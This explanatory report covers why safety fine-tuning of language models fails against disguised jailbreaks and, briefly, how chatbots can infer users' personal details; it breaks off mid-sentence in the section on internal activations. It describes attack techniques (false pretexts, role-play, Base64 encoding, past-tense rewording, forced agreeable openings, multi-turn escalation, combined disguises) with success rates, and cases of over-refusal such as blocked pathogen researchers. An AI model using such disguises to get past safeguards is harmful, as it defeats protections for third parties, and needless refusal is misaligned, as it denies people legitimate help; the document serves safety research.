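# The limits of safety fine-tuning against disguised jailbreak prompts, and the risks left open, including the profiling of users

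## What safety fine-tuning, jailbreaks and user profiling are

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. Safety fine-tuning is training, done after the initial pre-training, that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer safe ones. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through some form of it. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets round this training. User profiling is a separate risk in which a model infers personal details from what someone writes. A model can often work out where a person lives or how old they are from ordinary conversation, and developers did not design safety fine-tuning with that in mind.

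### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "For dinner we had", it spreads over hundreds of candidates. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each step depending on everything before it:

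P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The opening words of a reply therefore strongly influence the rest. A reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal.

The probabilities come from pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes. The result is a "base model". For a language model, a mistake at this stage means only a bad prediction. A chemistry textbook and a forum thread on picking locks count equally as text to predict, so a base model given the first half of some dangerous instructions will continue them as it would any other text.

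A base model has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on questions followed by useful answers. If none of those answers were refusals, the assistant would help with whatever the model can predict. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the data before pre-training, which leaves less to extract. But much knowledge is useful to honest and dishonest people alike, and a model without it would be a worse assistant.

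Safety fine-tuning usually works by training the model on examples of good refusals or by rewarding the replies that human judges prefer. Both methods adjust the weights set in pre-training, so that a refusal becomes the most likely continuation after a request that resembles the harmful ones in the training examples. The model has no explicit rule to look up, so its response to a request unlike any of those examples depends on how it generalised from them.

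A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. But a reply may open with a refusal or a disclaimer and still supply the harmful material, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium. They therefore score separately whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help with it. Under their rules, a reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it counts as unsafe. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, for example because it mistakes a question about killing a frozen process on a laptop for one about violence.

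### Jailbreaks, and the words for describing them

As a harmless example, suppose an online bookshop runs an assistant trained by its developer never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. If a customer asks outright who the murderer is, the assistant refuses to answer.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the assistant that makes this safeguard fail. A *covert prompt* is a jailbreak that hides its purpose so that the request looks harmless. For example, the customer claims to be a teacher and asks for a quiz on the book with an answer key, and the key includes the murderer's name. Some jailbreaks are not covert. An automatic search can find strings of near-gibberish that make the safeguard fail when a user adds them to an undisguised request. Kumari's *Explained* lists disguises in actual use, including role-play, coded or misspelled language, and a series of innocent questions that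 drifts towards the forbidden one.

A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one behaviour. For example, a customer might learn the ending of one famous novel by asking the bookshop's assistant to summarise a published study guide, but be unable to get other endings that way. A *universal jailbreak* works across many prohibited requests without redesign. The quiz would be universal in this sense if the customer could use it for other novels by changing only the title.

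The distinction had large practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* traces the order to a suspected narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, a harmless-looking request to a coding assistant. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending the model, argued that the flaws it found were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The company has since put Fable 5 back into service.

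Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the non-profit FAR.AI, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as biology or cyberattack, so a technique that works only on cyberattack can qualify. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* requires consistent success across "a wide variety of harmful queries" but sets no threshold. In a later post proposing a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic scores breadth by degree, giving zero to a technique that works on a single software vulnerability. Scoring by degree seems the most sensible approach, but much of the published evidence consists of counts of "universal" jailbreaks, which mean little unless the threshold is given.

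The *attack success rate* is the share of tries on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, so it depends on what counts as a try. Suppose the customer sends the assistant the quiz request ten times for each of 200 novels. Of these 2,000 attempts, 60 succeed, spread over 30 novels. The attack success rate is 3% if each attempt counts as a try, or 15% if the ten attempts for each novel count as one try.

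To judge a jailbreak's effect, it also helps to know how often a model gives unsafe answers without one. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then in jailbroken form. On average, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies to the jailbroken ones. The 18.65% figure alone overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because many of those failures would have occurred with the plain requests too.

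A *safety classifier* is a separate system that inspects prompts, replies or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can block the prompt or reply. In the bookshop example, it would be a second program that reads each reply and withholds any that names the murderer. Classifiers also over-refuse. Anthropic says it deliberately gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a "safety margin", within which they block requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger than for earlier models.

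A classifier does not change the model's weights, so a commercial service can be hard to jailbreak even if its model's safety fine-tuning is weak. A test of the whole service cannot show whether the classifier or the fine-tuning blocked an attack.

### What a request for a recipe gives away

*Attribute inference* means working out a personal fact, such as age or location, from text that does not state it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment complaining about a commute, in which the writer always gets stuck at a nasty intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre used particularly there.

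Staab and colleagues study deliberate profiling, in which an adversary collects a person's forum posts and instructs a model to profile the author, or sets up a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to draw personal details out of its users. *Accidental profiling* is attribute inference that happens as a by-product of ordinary use, with no one seeking the information.

An invented conversation shows how little a user needs to say to be profiled. A user asks a chatbot for a pie that will use up a lot of silverbeet and warm everyone up on a freezing August night. The chatbot suggests one with walnuts. The user asks for a version without nuts, because the younger boy will be taking the leftovers to kindy, and adds that the pie has to keep until nine, when the user's daughter finishes her shift and collects her two sons. The chatbot adjusts the recipe. The user then says the pastry has never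 come out as well as it did in home economics at school, the year Charles married Diana, and asks what is going wrong.

The user probably lives in Australia or New Zealand, where chard is called silverbeet, kindergarten is commonly called "kindy", and August is cold. The wedding took place in 1981, when a pupil in a home economics class was probably between twelve and seventeen, so the user is around sixty in 2026. The boys' mother is the user's daughter, so the user is a grandparent who looks after two grandchildren while their mother works evenings.

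The user didn't mean to reveal any of this, and gave nearly every detail to get help with the pie. Some of the inferences improve the answer, because a cook in Australia or New Zealand wants metric quantities and vegetables that are in season in August. That makes it hard to say where understanding a request ends and profiling begins. The inferences could also be wrong. If the user taught that class in 1981 instead of attending it, the estimated age is wrong by years, and so any advice based on it is wrong too.

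### Why refusal training misses both

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that look harmful. The teacher's quiz and the pie example both look harmless, and they resemble the harmless half of the model's training examples. The quiz is meant to get the forbidden ending, but the pie example has no hidden purpose to detect, because nobody asked for the inference.

Models may also refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Maple and colleagues consider this as one explanation for why three of the five larger models they benchmarked gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. They also consider that the models may have been robust, that they may not have understood the altered prompts, and that the automatic judge may have made errors. Their data do not show which explanation is correct.

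The parallel is limited, because a jailbreak has an attacker and mostly harms other people, whereas accidental profiling exposes the user. The remedies may also differ. Staab and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in 2023 did not filter requests to profile someone, and they observed that safety work had concentrated on offensive or dangerous output. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse such requests, but the conversation about the pie doesn't contain one.

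### What "partial robustness" could mean

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had jailbroken every model it had tried. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Developers can claim only partial robustness, which can mean at least three different things.

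It could mean *fewer successes per attempt*. Kumari cites an Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Added classifiers caused the drop, so it is not evidence about safety fine-tuning. A low rate also doesn't stop a patient attacker by itself. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent, and a prompt that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. A low rate is much more useful to a developer who notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

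It could also mean that *each success takes more time or money*. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours to break the newer one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if the toolkit can find one at all. These estimates cover only finding a jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has published costs almost nothing. A high estimate also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model.

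Whether a defense seems to work can depend on whether it is judged by the attack's success rate or by the effort the attack takes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes models with a single safety rule, never to produce the word "purple". After fine-tuning, three models obeyed the rule on every ordinary test question. When an automatic search added a tailored string of characters to the questions, they obeyed it at most 3.5% of the time. Judged by success rate, the fine-tuning gave almost no protection against this attack. But it did make the attack take more effort, because the search needed longer strings and more steps than it had before fine-tuning.

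Finally, safeguards may offer *protection on some topics only*. Davies's team needed around five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and around ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the difference to where companies had invested. Timm and colleagues found a similar difference between topics when they compared two versions of Grok. Their experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers for chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber requests stayed about the same or rose. A single total across all five domains would have hidden the improvement in biology.

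## Sorting the disguised prompts that a model must withstand

Before testing a model against disguised prompts, a tester has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For a chatbot, the tester has a few practical choices to make, and each can greatly change the result.

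One choice is how much access to assume the attacker has. Most published tests of disguised prompts imitate a member of the public typing into a chat window, who can't see the model's weights, edit its earlier replies or change its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation). Someone who downloads a model with published weights can do all of this and also retrain the model, so a good result in the chat window is weak evidence that the model would withstand that person's attacks.

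The number of attempts also matters. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) gave GPT-4o reworded harmful requests and got harmful answers to 57% of them with one attempt at each, and to 88% with twenty. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead gave each tester 30 minutes per request. They point out that real attackers can take longer, and usually want answers to a few requests rather than the 240 in the test.

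The tester also has to say which harms count. Anthropic has published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should stop and those they are not meant to address. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, counts profanity and unsuitable specialist advice as well as violence, so its totals depend on the mix of harms.

Finally, the measured success rate depends on which judge decides whether an answer was harmful. The 88% for GPT-4o was measured with GPT-4 as the judge, and it was 65% with Llama 3 70B. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. On one set of replies, humans labelled as failures more than a third of those that one judge had counted as successes. Success rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

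### Two reasons why refusals fail

Suppose a bakery's AI assistant knows the recipe for the house honey cake, and the bakery has trained it to refuse anyone who asks for the recipe. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why such training fails, and most later work on jailbreaks uses its terms.

The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a customer tells the assistant to open its reply with an enthusiastic yes and then give the recipe. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, and training rewards the model for following harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun with a yes, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

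Wei and colleagues tried an opening of this kind on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, and the model gave harmful answers to seven of them (22%). It gave two harmful answers when the required opening was "Hello!" and one when the requests were made plainly. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the content of the opening mattered, not just the presence of an extra instruction.

The conflict is built into the way developers train these models. GPT-4 descends from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose training maximised a sum of roughly this form:

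reward for preferred replies − penalty for moving away from the earlier model + credit for predicting ordinary text

Only the reward term can favour refusing, since the other two terms hold the model close to the base model, which never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues conclude that making a model larger would not remove the conflict, because the objective causes it.

The other reason is *mismatched generalisation*, which means that a model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covers. This happens because pre-training uses a much wider range of text than safety training does. For example, a large model can learn Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, because it is common on the internet. Its developer probably never included Base64 requests among the examples of what to refuse, so the model can understand an encoded request without having learned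 to refuse it.

When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the requests.

They tested 30 ways of prompting on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and labelled the replies by hand. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies already knew about them. The best prompt, which combined several techniques, got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 94% of them. On each model, every request succeeded with at least one of the prompts. They then tried their three best prompts on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

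These figures are historical, since all three models are long out of date. The evidence for the explanation was also indirect. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, so they could show only that attacks designed around the two causes worked and that control versions mostly failed. Later studies of what happens inside a model test the explanation more directly.

A more recent experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers did the safety training themselves. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them, then tested the models on disguised requests. On the WildJailbreak test set, a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family gave unsafe or controversial replies 83% of the time both before and after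 training. On another set, Strata-Sword, the same model's rate fell from 59% to 38%. Ordinary refusal training carried over to some disguises but not others, as mismatched generalisation predicts. It may carry over better in larger models with far more safety data.

### What a disguise can hide

A disguised prompt can hide the purpose of a request, its wording, or the whole task. Sorting prompts by what they hide is useful because the cause of the failure, and how fixable it is, differ between these types.

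**Hiding the purpose.** Some disguised prompts state the request openly but give a false reason for it. For example, a customer who wants a bakery's honey cake recipe might say she is the new pastry chef and needs to check it for allergens. Or she might ask for a bedtime story in which a baker teaches her granddaughter to make the cake, with every quantity given.

Competing objectives better explain this case. The assistant's training rewards it for helping staff and for writing the stories people ask for, and the pretext gives those aims more weight against keeping the secret. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same cause with a similar case, a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question.

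**Some prompts hide the wording of the request.** The customer asks for the recipe in Welsh, or replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Or she avoids the words "recipe" and "honey cake" and asks what goes into the bowl for the golden thing in the window. Mismatched generalisation explains these cases. The assistant can work out what she means, but the bakery trained it to refuse plain questions in English.

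Wang and colleagues give a compact definition of what a model would need in order to withstand such disguises. They write z(x) for the meaning of a prompt x, including its underlying aim, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives reply y. For any two prompts x and x′, the model should satisfy:

if z(x) = z(x′), then p(y | x) ≈ p(y | x′)

Two prompts that mean the same thing should get the same reply, however they are worded. That goal is sensible for translated or encoded prompts, but it helps less with false pretexts, because the real new pastry chef might send exactly the same message as the impostor. A model that receives only the message has to treat the two people alike, however well it interprets the text.

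**Hiding the whole task.** The customer asks how much flour the bakery uses for a hundred honey cakes, which spices a person with allergies should know about, and how hot the oven should be for a dense cake. A bakery might happily answer each question, and she puts the recipe together at home. Alternatively, she escalates gradually, asking first about the history of honey cake, then why this one is so moist, and finally how much sour cream goes in. Kumari cites Microsoft's research on Crescendo, a technique of this second type that could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

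Mismatched generalisation is probably the main cause here too. Li and colleagues note that developers often train models to refuse using short conversations with a single request, so the examples seldom include harm that appears only across several messages. Competing objectives may also contribute, since after nine helpful answers a tenth is the natural continuation. If the customer asks each question in a new conversation, as real attackers can, no single conversation contains enough to justify a refusal.

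Actual jailbreaks often mix these disguises. Li and colleagues asked their testers to label each successful jailbreak with its main tactic, chosen from a list of seven. Three of the seven correspond closely to hiding the purpose, the wording and the whole task. Another, asking directly for the harmful thing, sometimes worked against all four defences in the study.

### Rewording alone can be enough

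Some of the disguises above take effort. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a simpler one, putting harmful requests into the past tense, to see whether models would still refuse when the wording had barely changed. In the bakery, the customer would ask how people *made* the honey cake instead of how to make it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in a different tense up to twenty times, and the attack counted as successful if any rewrite obtained a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, it worked on 88% of requests for GPT-4o, 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests and the other two models to none. Comparing twenty attempts with one direct request exaggerates the effect of rewording. The fairer comparison for GPT-4o is between one direct request and one rewrite, and the difference is still very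 large, at 1% against 57%.

It's less clear why the past tense works. Rewriting the requests in the future tense also worked, but less well, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and only 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models' safety training may have included more requests about the future or about hypothetical events, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. They also suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. If so, the change of tense hides the purpose as well as the wording, because it makes a practical question look like a historical one. Historical questions often are more innocent, and the failure lies in answering them with practical instructions.

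The attack succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content than on hacking and fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is because requests in the first group contain more words that signal harm, which can be enough to trigger a refusal whatever the tense. That fits the idea that the models had learned to refuse partly in response to surface features.

The attack worked on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, the two OpenAI reasoning models in the study, even though both wrote out their reasoning before answering. But many of these answers were too general to be much use to an attacker, so the percentages probably overstate the danger.

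More recent tests suggest that rewording still works. When Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models, a technique they call "soft paraphrase" succeeded in 29.21% of single-message attempts. Only impersonation did better, at 37.50%. They chose many of their prompts because those prompts were already known to work, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

### Several turns can succeed where one fails

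Li and colleagues tested four defences for the small open model Llama 3 8B, all of which had done well against automated single-message attacks. They hired experienced testers to attack the defended models through a chat window, with no limit on the number of turns. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, and both human reviewers and an automatic judge checked the successes.

The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a defence called CYGNET. The automated attacks in CYGNET's original paper succeeded on none, although under different conditions. For the other three defences, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks themselves and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The human testers still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Their successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

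This is good evidence that the earlier tests missed something, but weaker evidence that the number of turns was the reason. The comparison replaced both programs with skilled people and single messages with conversations. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to stop at one, and some of those attacks might have worked in a single message. Li and colleagues suggest restricting human testers to one turn, which would separate the two explanations.

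Cisco's May 2026 report covers much newer models. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table's middle column shows the success rate per single message, and the last column shows the rate per attack within a conversation.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
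| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

For most of the models in the table, conversations were more dangerous than single messages, and a low score on single messages did not guarantee a low score in conversation. But for all three Amazon models in the study, single messages were more dangerous. The two tests used different sets of prompts, which may be part of the explanation, since each gap reflects the choice of prompts as well as the number of turns. Of five conversational strategies, role-play, which hides the purpose of a request, was the most successful at 29.89% on average across the models, and gradual escalation, which hides the task, was the least successful at 20.04%.

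Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe without them. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add, a limitation they acknowledge. Still, for most models, their result points in the same direction as the work of Li and colleagues and an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in the earlier Cisco study, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message.

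Press coverage in July 2026 made the finding sound more specific than it was. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its headline also gives a success rate of 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in Cisco's report, which is for Grok across all topics tested, not for questions about biological weapons.

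### What a patch covers

A developer could reply that these are separate bugs that should be fixed as they turn up, and there is some evidence for this view. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests, each followed by a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 5% of the mix, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. They trained on 50 harmful behaviours and tested on 50 others, so the model had learned something general about the past tense, not just a list of forbidden questions.

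However, the patch also raised over-refusal of harmless requests about similar topics from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up only 2% of the training mix, over-refusal was 6%, but the attack still worked on 24% of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off.

Cisco's results also give some support to patching. Single-message failures were concentrated in a few techniques, so patching against those could lower the overall failure rate considerably.

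Training a model to resist one disguise may do nothing to protect it against another. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play. None of their role-play prompts worked on it, and it even refused a harmless request phrased as role-play. Yet each of the 32 harmful requests succeeded with some other technique. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern across generations. Strings of near-gibberish developed on another model worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with that attack. With the same judge, however, the past-tense attack's success rate rose from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% on GPT-4o.

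Attackers can also combine disguises. On Claude v1.3, demanding an agreeable opening never worked by itself, forbidding the usual refusal phrases worked on 16% of requests, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 38%. A prompt that used all three worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the idea that techniques a model withstands one at a time may succeed together. If so, the number of cases to patch grows quickly, since ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

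Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical picture of why training on some disguises need not protect against others. Their bound on how far a disguise can shift the model's internal representation of a request has this form, slightly simplified:

shift ≤ ρ × (E × cos α + L × sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the change that the disguise makes to the surface of the request, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation that the training covered. E shrinks as the training succeeds. L measures how sensitive the model is to changes that the training did not cover, and the training does not necessarily reduce it. The training protects the model when a new disguise resembles the old ones and α is near zero, but it guarantees nothing when the disguise is quite different and α is near 90 degrees.

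Wang and colleagues developed this framework for training on harmless trick questions, such as whether you can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. They did not measure α or L in real models, so the framework is more a way of thinking about the problem than a prediction. Training on the trick questions helped but left most of the problem in place. When they trained the DeepSeek model on 72,000 of these questions before its safety training, its rate of unsafe or controversial replies on WildJailbreak fell from 83% to 73%.

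So the isolated-bugs view seems to hold for particular wordings but not for disguises as a whole. It is weakest for false pretexts. The bakery could train its assistant to refuse anyone who claims to be the new pastry chef, but then the real one couldn't get the recipe either. Similarly, The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The bakery would do better to check who its staff are before they reach the assistant, because refusal training can't do that.

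## Training the model to refuse, and what the training changes inside it

Developers usually teach refusal in stages, first with example replies and then with people's preferences. Each stage has an objective, a formula that scores the model's behaviour and determines which way training moves the weights. The bakery assistant that must keep its honey cake recipe secret can illustrate each stage.

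### Four training objectives

**Supervised fine-tuning** is the simplest method. The developer collects requests, writes the reply that the assistant should have given to each, and trains the model to make those replies more likely. The training minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the request and the earlier tokens. The logarithms are natural. Suppose the right reply to a recipe request has three tokens, "I", "can't" and "say", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.21. The training examples also need to include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to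 refuse everything.

The formula gives every token the same weight, although the first few often determine whether the model refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this spreads training over text that has little to do with safety. They see this as one cause of the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training.

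**A reward model** lets developers use comparisons, which people can make faster than they can write good replies. People see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score r. The usual loss is:

loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The preferred reply is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 and the leaked recipe 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

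**Reinforcement learning** then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without a restraint, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training maximises:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ q)

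The average runs over replies that the model itself writes. The starting model is q, the model in training is p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

The penalty is zero when the two agree. Suppose the assistant can only refuse, for a reward of 2, or give the recipe, for a reward of 0, and that it starts out refusing 20% of the time. With β = 1, the objective starts at 0.40. If the assistant refused 99% of the time, the average reward would be 1.98, but the penalty would be 1.54, leaving 0.44. The objective is highest, at 0.82, when the assistant refuses about 65% of the time. Halving β raises the best refusal rate to about 93%. The penalty that protects the model's other abilities therefore also limits its refusals, unless the reward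 for refusing is large enough to outweigh it. InstructGPT's objective had the same trade-off.

**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, uses the same pairs of replies but needs no separate reward model. Its loss is:

loss = − log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The square bracket measures how much training has favoured the preferred reply over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the refusal's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and halves the recipe's from 0.06 to 0.03, the bracket becomes 1.39 and, with β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on this comparison, so it can also fall when the recipe becomes less likely but the refusal becomes no more likely.

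### What to refuse, and how often

The developer, rather than any of these formulas, defines a good reply by writing the examples and instructing the people who compare replies. This includes deciding whether the model should refuse outright or give a safe partial answer.

Suppose a customer says her own honey cake comes out dry and asks how the bakery keeps its cake moist. A flat refusal would protect the recipe but wouldn't help her. The assistant could instead give a partial answer, explaining that honey holds water and that overbaking dries a cake, without revealing the bakery's quantities. Partial answers suit requests that honest and dishonest people word the same way, because the assistant doesn't have to guess whether the person asking is honest.

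A partial answer is harder to get right than a flat refusal, because the model has to estimate how much each detail gives away. An attacker can also collect harmless-looking details over several conversations. Flat refusals are easier to check as well, since a tester can see at once that a refusal contains nothing but has to know the recipe to tell whether a partial answer has leaked some of it. A flat refusal therefore makes more sense where even a small hint could do serious harm.

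The developer also has to decide how readily the model should refuse. If the bakery's assistant receives 1,000 messages about honey cake, 50 of them from people trying to get the recipe, a cautious version might refuse 48 of those 50, but also 190 of the 950 harmless messages. A more relaxed version might refuse 40 of the 50 and only 19 of the harmless ones. The cautious version blocks eight more attempts to get the recipe but refuses 171 more harmless messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do, and a developer might reasonably choose differently for cake recipes and for pathogens.

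Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this trade-off in a real model when they patched it against past-tense requests. The version that stopped the attack completely also refused far more harmless questions. This could happen because the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it distinguishes them well enough but refuses for other reasons. In the second case, better training might reduce both successful attacks and needless refusals. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which explanation is right.

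### How safe and unsafe inputs come apart

Each token has its own long list of numbers, called activations, which the model's layers update one after another. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety fine-tuning changes these activations. They invented a small artificial language because real training data are too messy to show exactly what a model has and hasn't been trained on.

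Each input in this artificial language names a task and something to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe alone. In English, for example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. The artificial tasks were simple substitutions of one symbol for another. A small model learned the language's grammar, then how to carry out the tasks. Safety fine-tuning then taught it to output a special "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe.

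Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a method called unlearning, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely:

loss = ℓ(y⁺) − γ × ℓ(y⁻)

Here ℓ is the supervised loss for a reply, and γ sets how strongly the training discourages the rejected one. If ℓ(y⁺) is 1, ℓ(y⁻) is 2 and γ is 0.5, the total is 0. If the rejected reply becomes less likely, so that ℓ(y⁻) rises to 4, the total falls to −1.

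To see whether the model separated safe from unsafe inputs, they averaged the activations for each group and computed a score for every input:

τ = distance from the unsafe average − distance from the safe average

An input 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 units from the safe average scores 5 − 2 = 3, meaning it is closer to the safe group. After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

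They traced the separation to a small change in the weights. If W is a layer's weights before safety fine-tuning and ΔW is the change, then for activations a the layer now computes:

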